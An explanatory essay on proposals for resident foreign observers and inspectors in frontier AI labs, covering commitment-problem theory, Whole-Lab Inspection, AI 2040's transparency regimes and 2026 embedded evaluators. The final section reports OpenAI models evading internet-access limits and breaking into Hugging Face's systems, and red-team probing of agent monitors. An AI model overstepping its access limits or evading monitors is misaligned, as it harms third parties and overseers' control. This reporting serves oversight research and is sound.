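# Resident foreign observers inside a leading state's AI laboratories

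## Why a leading state might admit foreign observers

A resident foreign observer works continuously at a site in another country, rather than making short visits, and reports on what happens there. American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants on roughly these terms from 1988. Some writers on AI policy now want something similar at frontier AI labs, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that states are keeping an agreement to stop certain research. In one of them, an international authority would post full-time auditors inside AI companies. Whole-Lab Inspection, another 2026 plan, starts from the same idea. No rival state's observers live in any frontier lab today, so the case for putting them there rests on proposals and on experience in other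 fields.

The proposals respond to a rival's fear of what the state leading in advanced AI will do with its lead. The leading state can promise, perhaps sincerely, not to use its advantage against anyone. But the promise only begins to matter once that state has grown strong, when the rival can do least about a breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let the United States get its way on every issue indefinitely. A state that expected this might attack first.

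It is far from clear that AI can deliver such an advantage. Patell and Guest stress that the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent opponent. They also point out that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a rival government quick to strike in a crisis.

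### The commitment problem

The standard account of why such promises fail also comes from Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war is destructive and there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer. One reason they miss it is that each has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot make a believable promise today if it will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

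Suppose a leading state and a rival are in a dispute over stakes worth 100. This example follows Fearon's structure, with invented numbers. The rival has a 40% chance of winning a war now. Whoever wins, war would leave the rival worse off by 15 and the leader by 10, so fighting now is worth 25 to the rival (40 minus 15). Once the leader's AI programme matures, the rival's chance of winning falls to 10%.

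| | War now | War after the shift | Settlement promised today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the rival | 40 − 15 = 25 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 30 |
| Worth to the leader | 60 − 10 = 50 | 90 − 10 = 80 | 70 |

Both sides would do better under the settlement than by fighting now. After the shift, though, the leader can break the settlement and offer the rival nothing, and the rival will accept that because fighting would leave it even worse off. The rival can foresee this, so it chooses the 25 it would get from fighting today over a promise of 30 that the leader need not keep.

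Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asked how much a state can credibly promise. A state will never settle for less than it could win by force, so after the shift the leader will insist on at least 80 and can credibly offer at most 20. That is less than the 25 its rival could get by fighting before the shift. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more from one period to the next than peace would save. In the example, the leader's prospects in war improve by 30, while peace saves 25. A slower shift or a more destructive war would leave room for a deal. A large enough transfer up front might also do so. Powell's full model includes such transfers, but the example ignores them by supposing that nearly all the stakes lie in the future.

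Fearon uses 1914 as an example. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have liked to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy whatever Russia had promised, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks the fear of decline probably did not cause the war by itself, but made German leaders more willing to risk it.

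Neither side in the worked example is uncertain about anything, including the other's strength and motives. The rival fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears any later attack. This is a problem for the case for observers, because they mainly supply information, and better information about the leader's good intentions would not change any figure in the table.

Observers can help with a pledge not to gain power, even though a pledge not to abuse it afterward looks close to hopeless in these models. The leading state might, for instance, promise not to train AI systems above some agreed level. Such a promise can hold if the rival would learn of a breach while it is still strong enough to respond. The danger is then breakout, a fast move from compliance to a decisive forbidden capability before others can react.

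The leader has its own reasons to admit foreign observers. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state has an interest in keeping the peace, since peace lets its power keep growing. Fearon adds that such a state may even gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, if doing so prevents an attack. Real rivals are also less certain than the one in the table. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. Patell and Guest argue that, given these doubts, a modest increase in the rival's confidence could be enough to prevent a war.

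### Monitor, tripwire, hostage

An observer's most obvious job is to report what is happening in the laboratories. This bears on Fearon's other cause of war, private information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that satellites can give a fair estimate of a country's data centers. They cannot show which algorithms run there or what the resulting models can do. Rendall and colleagues argue that because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, two governments could each go into a war expecting to win. Monitoring might bring those expectations closer together. It could also backfire, as the LessWrong post acknowledges, if what the rival learns frightens it more.

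An observer can also serve as a tripwire, a presence too weak to stop a violation but placed so that a violation sets off a response. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the classic theory of tripwires, and the Allied garrisons in West Berlin are the standard example. In a lab, the tripwire would be the observer's access. A host that wants to cheat must either do so with the observer present or expel the observer, which the rival would be certain to notice. This can work even if the observer sees little, but the rival must have decided beforehand how it will respond to an expulsion and be able to carry out that response.

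A hostage is something of value that one side puts at risk to make its promises credible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a significant number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitments, that country could seize or destroy the chips. They acknowledge that the loss might matter little to an economy transformed by AI, and that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back. Foreign observers would be a different kind of hostage, because citizens of the rival who work every day inside the leader's main lab would be among the casualties if the rival bombed it. Their presence would therefore reassure the leader more than the rival, which may be one reason for a leader to let them in.

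The case for admitting observers depends heavily on their nationality and employer. A rival will most readily believe its own citizens and would be directly affected by their expulsion, but they are also the people the leader has most reason to suspect of spying. Staff of an international body would be easier to admit, but the rival would have to trust the body to pass on bad news promptly, and its inspectors may still be loyal to their home countries. Scher imagines a technical body with staff from certain member states and leaves its exact design open as a political question. Nationals of third countries may be a compromise, although the rival might react less sharply to their removal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* acknowledges that it can be hard to find a third party everyone trusts.

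### What a frontier lab contains

Chips, the specialized processors on which AI runs, are the easiest things to check. They are physical, they sit in large data centers, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. For these reasons, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) concludes that controls on chips are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms. A training run is a long computation on many chips that turns data into a model. It produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

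A person can memorize many algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better models, and leave the building with them. The work of developing them is also hard to detect from outside. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, an American and a Chinese model, took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. But many ideas that do well in small tests disappoint in large ones, so a lab that wants to build the most advanced models eventually has to run larger experiments, which are easier to notice.

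Few people can do this work. Scher thinks tens of thousands worldwide is a reasonable estimate, though the figure could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one counts. An observer could interview them, and might notice when a team stops coming to meetings. But AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already have what Rendall and colleagues call a crucial role in AI engineering, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. An observer could not track agents by their attendance at meetings, and software is easy to copy and hard to find, although monitoring it closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. An observer in such a lab would spend much of the day reading logs and code, probably with the help of AI tools. Scher describes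 automated reviewers that would report possible violations without showing the underlying code to human inspectors.

Resident observers have an advantage over visiting inspectors because a research programme can change direction between two visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. However, even a resident can only report on the building he or she works in. In Patell and Guest's account, the rival wants to know whether the AI systems it knows about are safe from its point of view, and whether there are others it does not know about. Observers in the main labs help with the first question, but the rival still needs satellites, spies and some way of tracking chips to find secret data centres.

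The leading American labs are private companies, so the government making the promise does not own the labs where observers would check it. It would have to admit observers on the companies' behalf, by law or by contract. Patell and Guest think the distinction between company and state matters less than it seems. The US government already buys from these firms, through awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume closer ties than exist, as Chinese military researchers did when they treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. An observer at a company would still see little of what an army or intelligence agency does with a model after delivery.

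### Enough access, but not too much

States seldom accept foreign observers, even though observers could make their promises believable. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off, in which access wide enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that make the host less safe. In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. A deal works only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating that it deters it, and if the monitoring state doesn't learn so much that it would do better to exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own arms, than to keep the deal.

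Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deterrence needs a 60% chance of detecting a violation in each period. If the host can safely allow access that gives an 80% chance, any level of access that gives between 60% and 80% will work. If the host becomes vulnerable at 40%, no level of access works and there is no agreement, even though both sides would have gained from one.

Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, some deal is always available, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side can respond. The monitoring state would be no worse off than with no deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. This is encouraging for observers, but the model assumes periods so short that one period of cheating is unlikely to succeed before the other side can react. That assumption may not hold for AI, and the model doesn't cover a breakout that is over before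 the observers' report reaches home.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence is strong on the trade-off itself. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its weaknesses. The most successful limits of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they study, which include the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

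The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, requires inspectors at a modest number of big, slow plants. A ban on turning existing material into bombs would require them at many military bases, looking for a small activity that is easy to disguise. Research on algorithms is closer to the second case, with the added difficulty that the same work serves civilian and military purposes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this as a general dilemma for arms control, because states want to curb the military competition without giving up the civilian benefits.

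The other factor is what else an inspector could learn on site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian firms in a country with a free press than at military sites in a closed one, which favours American labs. But the most valuable secrets in an AI lab are the weights and the methods, which an observer might need to examine. Unlike an inspector who looks at a missile, an observer who understands a new training method may go home with most of what is needed to use it. Fearon's rising state might choose to share some of its strength for the sake of peace, but few governments would want to do so unintentionally.

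The usual way to protect secrets during an inspection is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits such as closed rooms or covered equipment. It works best when inspectors can check what they need to without seeing what the state wants to hide. An observer who only counted chips and read power meters would learn little worth stealing, but would probably miss a new method that a few researchers were testing on eight chips.

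## Two proposals of 2026: Whole-Lab Inspection and AI 2040

The opposite of managed access is to let foreign inspectors see nearly everything. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China do this in each other's leading AI companies, and call it Whole-Lab Inspection. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and credit the premise to its director, Dan Hendrycks. In July 2026, a month before their article, the AI Futures Project, a group best known for forecasting, released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries agree to slow AI development. It compares four ways of handling research under such a deal, two of which would have American and Chinese auditors working inside a sealed site.

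### Inspectors who can read everything

Choussat and Khoja think human inspectors could verify a slowdown deal now, if the two governments wanted it enough to put up with exposing their trade secrets. They are responding to sceptics who argue that no country would accept that exposure, and that the tools for monitoring chips without exposing secrets cannot yet stop a determined state from faking the results. The sceptics conclude that a deal has to wait for years of research.

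The inspectors would work beside lab and data-centre staff, where they could examine hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to company messages, worklogs, code repositories and records of how the company uses its chips. They could see roughly what a company's chief information security officer can, but could not operate anything. Most of the records already exist. Companies log experiments to keep track of computing power, and most, according to Choussat and Khoja, record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. The inspectors could not read all of these records, so AI agents would search them for possible violations and the inspectors would investigate what the agents found. The company could supply the agents, but it might tamper with them if it wanted to cheat. Outside agents would need access to most of the company's secrets to be of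 much use.

Inspectors would mainly check compliance with a limit on autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. They would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and find out whether these were attempts to build more capable AI. They could also track how much computing power a company uses to run its own models internally, limit how long agents work without supervision, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs or approving a model's release. Governments might also restrict post-training, the stage after initial training in which developers add skills and shape a model's behaviour. Inspectors would measure how much a model had improved, check which skills the datasets were meant to teach, and block the release of a model that had improved too much. Safety training and narrow scientific uses, such as medicine,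 could stay on an approved list.

Some of these tasks require more than reading. An inspector with read-only access might see an AI agent start a forbidden training run, but a company manager or the host government would have to stop it. The plan therefore needs a rule for how fast the host must act and who decides when the host and the inspector disagree, but Choussat and Khoja do not give one. They also do not say what happens if the host wants to remove an inspector it suspects of spying.

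They compare an unapproved training run to a plane trying to leave a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is convincing for a run on tens of thousands of chips. It is less convincing for a few researchers testing a new method on eight chips, because a search that starts with the biggest jobs would reach theirs last. Access to code and messages would help, but employees who know that a foreign government reads their messages can talk in person instead.

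The article responds to worries about leaks by arguing that states can already steal lab secrets fairly easily, so official access would change little. If this is right, inspectors are also less necessary, since each government could learn about the other's research by spying. But as Harack and colleagues point out, a state may be unwilling to reveal evidence from its spies for fear of exposing how they got it, and it cannot count on them to keep succeeding. Both governments can argue openly about an inspector's findings.

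#### Hidden sites and refused access

To find large hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja propose that the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records. Each side would compare the total with the computing power in declared projects, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the records. If the world had 10 million advanced AI chips, an error of 1% would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough to fill a very large data centre. If training spread across many small sites works well, as Harack and colleagues assume it will, a cheat would not need to keep those chips in one place.

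If the United States or China refused access, or withdrew it later, the other could respond by imposing export controls or sabotaging important chip suppliers. It could also attack training runs by corrupting the data or by damaging the chips with a computer worm like Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Choussat and Khoja conclude that either country could still slow AI development without the other's consent.

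Either government could do these things today without inspectors. Inspectors would give each a reason to hold back, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less need to attack on suspicion. But a tripwire needs a planned response, and the article lists possible responses without matching them to particular violations. If a lab closed one floor to inspectors for a week, the rival government would have to choose between sabotage and doing very little. The threat of cyberattack might also make the host less willing to admit inspectors, since it would wonder whether they were helping to prepare an attack.

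Military and intelligence sites are a harder case. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the article, a sceptic argued that classified sites would be closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in an important technology. A defender of the plan replied that a rival only needs to know where large numbers of chips are, and that an owner's refusal to reveal what the chips are used for would justify sabotage, much as states have treated nuclear enrichment plants that turned inspectors away. But every major power has good reasons to keep some of its computers secret, and this rule would make all the large ones legitimate targets.

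### Four regimes for research secrets

*AI 2040* is a story about Plan A, the course that the AI Futures Project recommends. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the story as a year-by-year account in which the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would and sometimes try to thwart it. The project's members do not expect Plan A to happen. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance.

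The group wants any transparency regime to meet three conditions. The American and Chinese governments must be able to verify the deal without trusting each other, the model weights must be safe even from state spies, and the public must keep its access to advanced AI. In the group's view, all four regimes meet these conditions, but the regimes treat research very differently.

Under total research transparency, nearly all research, including algorithms, code and documentation, becomes public at once. The weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material stay locked inside the research data centres. American and Chinese auditors still work there, with monitoring devices, to make sure companies record everything they do.

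Filtered transparency puts the researchers and their computers inside a guarded boundary. Auditors from both countries work there too, with enough access to check compliance and judge safety. They write reports on matters such as the models' current abilities, and both sides approve and redact the versions released to the outside world. Information can enter freely, but only the redacted reports, the researchers and finished models may leave. The models go to separate data centres that run them for customers.

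Algorithmic security also closes the boundary to people, so researchers and auditors live on site and may not leave or send out any information. The AI Futures Project thinks this is necessary if the aim is to protect algorithms, because people who come and go regularly would almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their governments.

The last regime, which the group calls "shut it all down", would ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power. Inspectors would visit sites to check the chips against their owners' declarations, and would not need to see any code. The *AI 2040* scenario includes about six months of this regime in 2029.

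| Regime | Who sees new research | Foreign auditors | Rough guess of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | On site, checking that records are complete | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | People inside, plus readers of redacted reports | On site, with people coming and going | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only people inside | On site, unable to leave | 14% |
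| Shut it all down | No large-scale research to see | Physical inspection only | Not applicable |

The percentages are guesses by people who say they are not security experts and would like to see experts' forecasts. They also don't specify a time period, although a secret that leaks after three years may do little harm. The figure for total transparency is 67% rather than 100% because some progress consists of better datasets, large parts of which would stay closed.

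Letting researchers and auditors go home and allowing redacted reports raises the leak from 14% to 47%. Publishing nearly everything adds only another 20 percentage points. If these figures are even roughly right, most of the secrecy is lost once researchers and auditors can leave the site, and a host that allows this gains fairly little from its other precautions.

Algorithmic security avoids the problem but has serious drawbacks. Few good researchers would agree to be shut in for years, and an auditor who cannot communicate cannot report a violation. The AI Futures Project accepts that governments would in effect have to trust the auditors inside, since nobody outside would know enough to supervise them. A daily signal meaning only "compliant" or "not compliant" would reveal almost nothing else, and a missed signal could serve as an alarm. But the government receiving it could not ask for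 reasons or tell whether someone had bribed or threatened its auditor into sending "compliant".

### Heavy weights, light methods

Weights and methods leak in different ways because they differ so much in size. In the plan for total transparency, all the information leaving a research site passes through a channel that carries about one megabyte a second. Suppose that a thief wants a model of one terabyte, which is about a trillion weights at one byte each:

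1 terabyte ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

The thief would need the whole channel for all of that time. With 1% of the channel, the theft would take more than three years. Other users would be bidding for the channel in a continuous auction, and a copy of everything sent would go into a public database, where someone might notice the theft.

A new training method might fit on five pages, or about 15 kilobytes of text. The channel could carry that in 0.015 seconds, and a person who understood the method would not need the channel, because they could remember it. Observers are therefore a much greater threat to algorithmic secrets than to weights. A host can search them for storage devices at the gate and hide the weights from them, as Plan A does for everyone, including the researchers. But it would have to keep observers inside to stop them from leaving with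 what they remember.

The AI Futures Project also worries that someone could hide pieces of a model in the reports that leave a sealed site. This looks slow, because carrying out a terabyte would take 100 million reports if each could conceal 10 kilobytes. A few pages about a method, however, would fit in one or two reports.

#### The case for publishing

The AI Futures Project favors publishing methods over trying hard to keep them secret, partly because secrecy is difficult to maintain but mainly because publication would lead to better decisions. The two governments would have to decide which kinds of research are too dangerous, and under today's secrecy the only technical experts with current information work for the companies concerned. Publication would let academics, rival companies and courts check the companies' claims. The group also thinks it would weaken the incentive to race,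 because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors see the same day.

It also expects publication to make cheating harder. A company or government might hope to outwit a small team of overworked official auditors, but it could not predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in the records. The auditors would still be essential, because outsiders can only study activity that somebody has recorded.

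However, published algorithms would help any covert project. The AI Futures Project considers bad regulation the bigger danger, and it would limit the damage mainly by preventing the development of new algorithms. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the plan does nothing to stop research that might find a fundamentally more efficient way for AI to learn. Under total transparency, such a discovery would reach everyone before governments had agreed whether to ban it. The AI Futures Project also concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the idea.

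### Narrower jobs for inspectors

Earlier work on verifying AI agreements mostly gives people a smaller role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the closest in spirit to Whole-Lab Inspection. It argues that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres straight away to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. But Scher and Thiergart think most of the approaches they review would need years of research first.

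Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors confirm, at the start of an agreement and periodically afterwards, that buildings and hardware are as declared. They are optimistic about this because a person walking through a data centre sees little beyond the layout, equipment and cables they came to check. They also discuss a separate role, the assessor, who would examine code, data and models inside a tightly controlled facility. The verifying state would trust a human assessor more easily than a purely automated test, but the host would rightly worry that the assessor might remember or pass on secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in confidential computing, in which a protected machine runs tests that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's data to the other.

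They also doubt that interviews work when the stakes are high. A state that is breaking an agreement can keep inspectors away from employees who have seen something, or give the forbidden work only to people it trusts. Whole-Lab Inspection partly answers this, because residents who see the staff every day are harder to steer than visitors with an appointment. But residency does not help with loyal employees who lie well.

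Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take interviews more seriously. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each able in principle to detect violations by itself. Three use technology in or attached to the chips. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues list inspections to find undeclared chips among 15 supplementary methods that they consider too limited or too easy to get around to count as layers. Inspections fall short partly because somebody has to suspect a site before inspectors can visit it.

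The layers that depend on people work because it is hard for a large group to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of revealing it (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them does is 94% if 287 people know, but less than 10% if only ten know. A careful violator would therefore keep the group small, which is easier when AI agents can replace many of the people who might have talked. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers should meet employees regularly in person, to make it harder for a government to silence those employees, and that interviews should keep to an agreed list of questions to protect secrets.

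Human auditors could also run the technical tests, choosing each test based on the last result. This is more flexible than a fixed programme, but they learn something about the host's work from every result they see. Arrangements range from letting an auditor learn only whether the host has complied to setting no limit on what the auditor can learn. An AI auditor might do the same job and then have its memory wiped, although Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

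The closest proposal to a resident observer in this literature is a clause in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where parties would accept continuous verification, possibly including inspectors on site. The United States and China could also interview AI researchers and place "embedded auditors" in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research organisations and projects that look very similar to forbidden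 research.

These auditors would go where a visitor would find it hardest to tell what was going on, which seems a sensible use of residents. Elsewhere the draft gives the host a good deal of protection. The host's officials may oversee interviews with its researchers, which would probably make the researchers less frank. Sensitive sites may get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. The host must open a suspected undeclared site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, but that decision needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of itself.

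The studies also differ on who should employ the inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that hosts may find third parties easier to trust, but that the great powers have better intelligence. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to do the interviews. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines the types of inspector in past arms control agreements and recommends starting with bilateral government oversight of labs while building the foundations of an international inspectorate. Choussat and Khoja would send Americans and Chinese directly, despite the greater risk of spying.

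### Objections and replies

The AI Futures Project calls its verification "trustless", and Friedman objects to the word. Each government would still have to trust the original declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and whatever body settled disputes. It would also have to trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. Publishing the research removes some of this need for trust, since anyone can check a public record and there is less left to spy on. Whole-Lab Inspection keeps the findings with the inspectors and their governments, so a public that doubted an accusation could not check it.

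*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, welcomes the plan's openness about how companies train AI but argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The critique argues that agreements are supposed to reduce the number of things countries fight over, while this one mainly gives them better information when they fight.

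The stakes would be high because Plan A also gives each country the means to destroy the other's computing power. Friedman describes Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and argues that a government could be tempted to seize or attack such exposed sites during a false alarm. An *AI 2040* author replied in a comment on the LessWrong critique that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one. The author said that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without a better structure.

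The critic was not persuaded, and replied that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas evidence that AI research has become dangerous would come from experts who are known for disagreeing with each other. An observer's report would usually be open to the same disagreement. Observers could report definite violations of a limit on the size of training runs, but under a rule against dangerous research, their government would have to decide whether to risk a crisis over a contested judgement.

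The objection about power is about why the leading state would sign at all. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the front. Friedman thinks these concessions would make the deal attractive to China and unacceptable to the United States, while China would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. If so, inspection will not help, because no settlement would be better for both sides than having none. The MIRI draft has the same problem, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead and the risk of leaks among its drawbacks. They accept both because they think the alternative is a serious chance of human extinction, but a government that did not share this fear would have little reason to agree.

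China might not want a deal either. The LessWrong critique puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and doubts that a confident China, ahead in batteries, robots and much else, would accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid a defeat it may not expect. The *AI 2040* author conceded that this would weaken China's reasons for signing, but replied that it would strengthen America's, since the side that is falling behind usually has more to gain from a deal. That is reasonable, but it also suggests that the two countries are unlikely to want a deal at the same time unless both come to fear AI more than they fear each other. Choussat and Khoja expect this to happen, because mass unemployment, terrorism or rogue AI agents would cause trouble everywhere, whichever country had built the AI.

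Even a signed deal might not last. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a chance of around 10% that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about 50% that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade in the same period. These estimates suggest that observers are more likely to lose their access than to be fooled. Friedman would begin with a smaller, more easily reversed step, such as managed access to declared civilian data centres, with third-party dispute resolution and a notice period for withdrawal. This would expose fewer secrets but leave out most of the research that the two larger plans are meant to control.

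Ajeya Cotra of METR, which assesses risks from frontier AI, gives qualified support to total transparency in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. Outside assessors currently have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish, which makes it hard to discover dangers nobody had thought to ask about. If everyone could see the research, outsiders could follow up anything that looked odd and check compliance directly. Rules would not need to cover every case in advance, because researchers at rival companies could object when someone broke the spirit of a rule.

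But Cotra calls the plan "a very tall order". It would destroy much of the value of the companies' intellectual property and require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system built on third-party auditing, and especially wants to develop assessments by people embedded in the companies. But Cotra warns that anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems can be trusted.

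## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The embedded assessments that Cotra hopes to develop began in 2026. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI come from nonprofits and private firms rather than governments, and none of them is checking whether one state has kept a promise to another. Their work is still the best evidence so far of what a foreign resident could learn in a frontier lab, because nobody else has come as close to doing a resident observer's job in one.

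Most outside testing is still done remotely. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it through an API, the kind of connection customers' software uses. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it. An evaluator with this access can learn a fair amount about a model's capabilities but not much about what the company is doing with it.

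### From one visitor to a resident team

In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

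The next visit followed an accident during internal testing, in which OpenAI models got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to find out how the agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

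In another exercise, one person from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and again found gaps. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected production, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators who have left cannot check later fixes, which is one of the better arguments for having resident observers.

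In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow down. Whole-Lab Inspection rests on much the same claim, applied to residents from a rival state. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

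On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a six-member METR team access to internal tools on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessors. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* notes, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

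OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, each under a separate agreement, and described the arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilots focus on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The METR pilot looks at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

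| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
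| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |

These terms give the evaluators much narrower access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for choosing credible groups when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.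 He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

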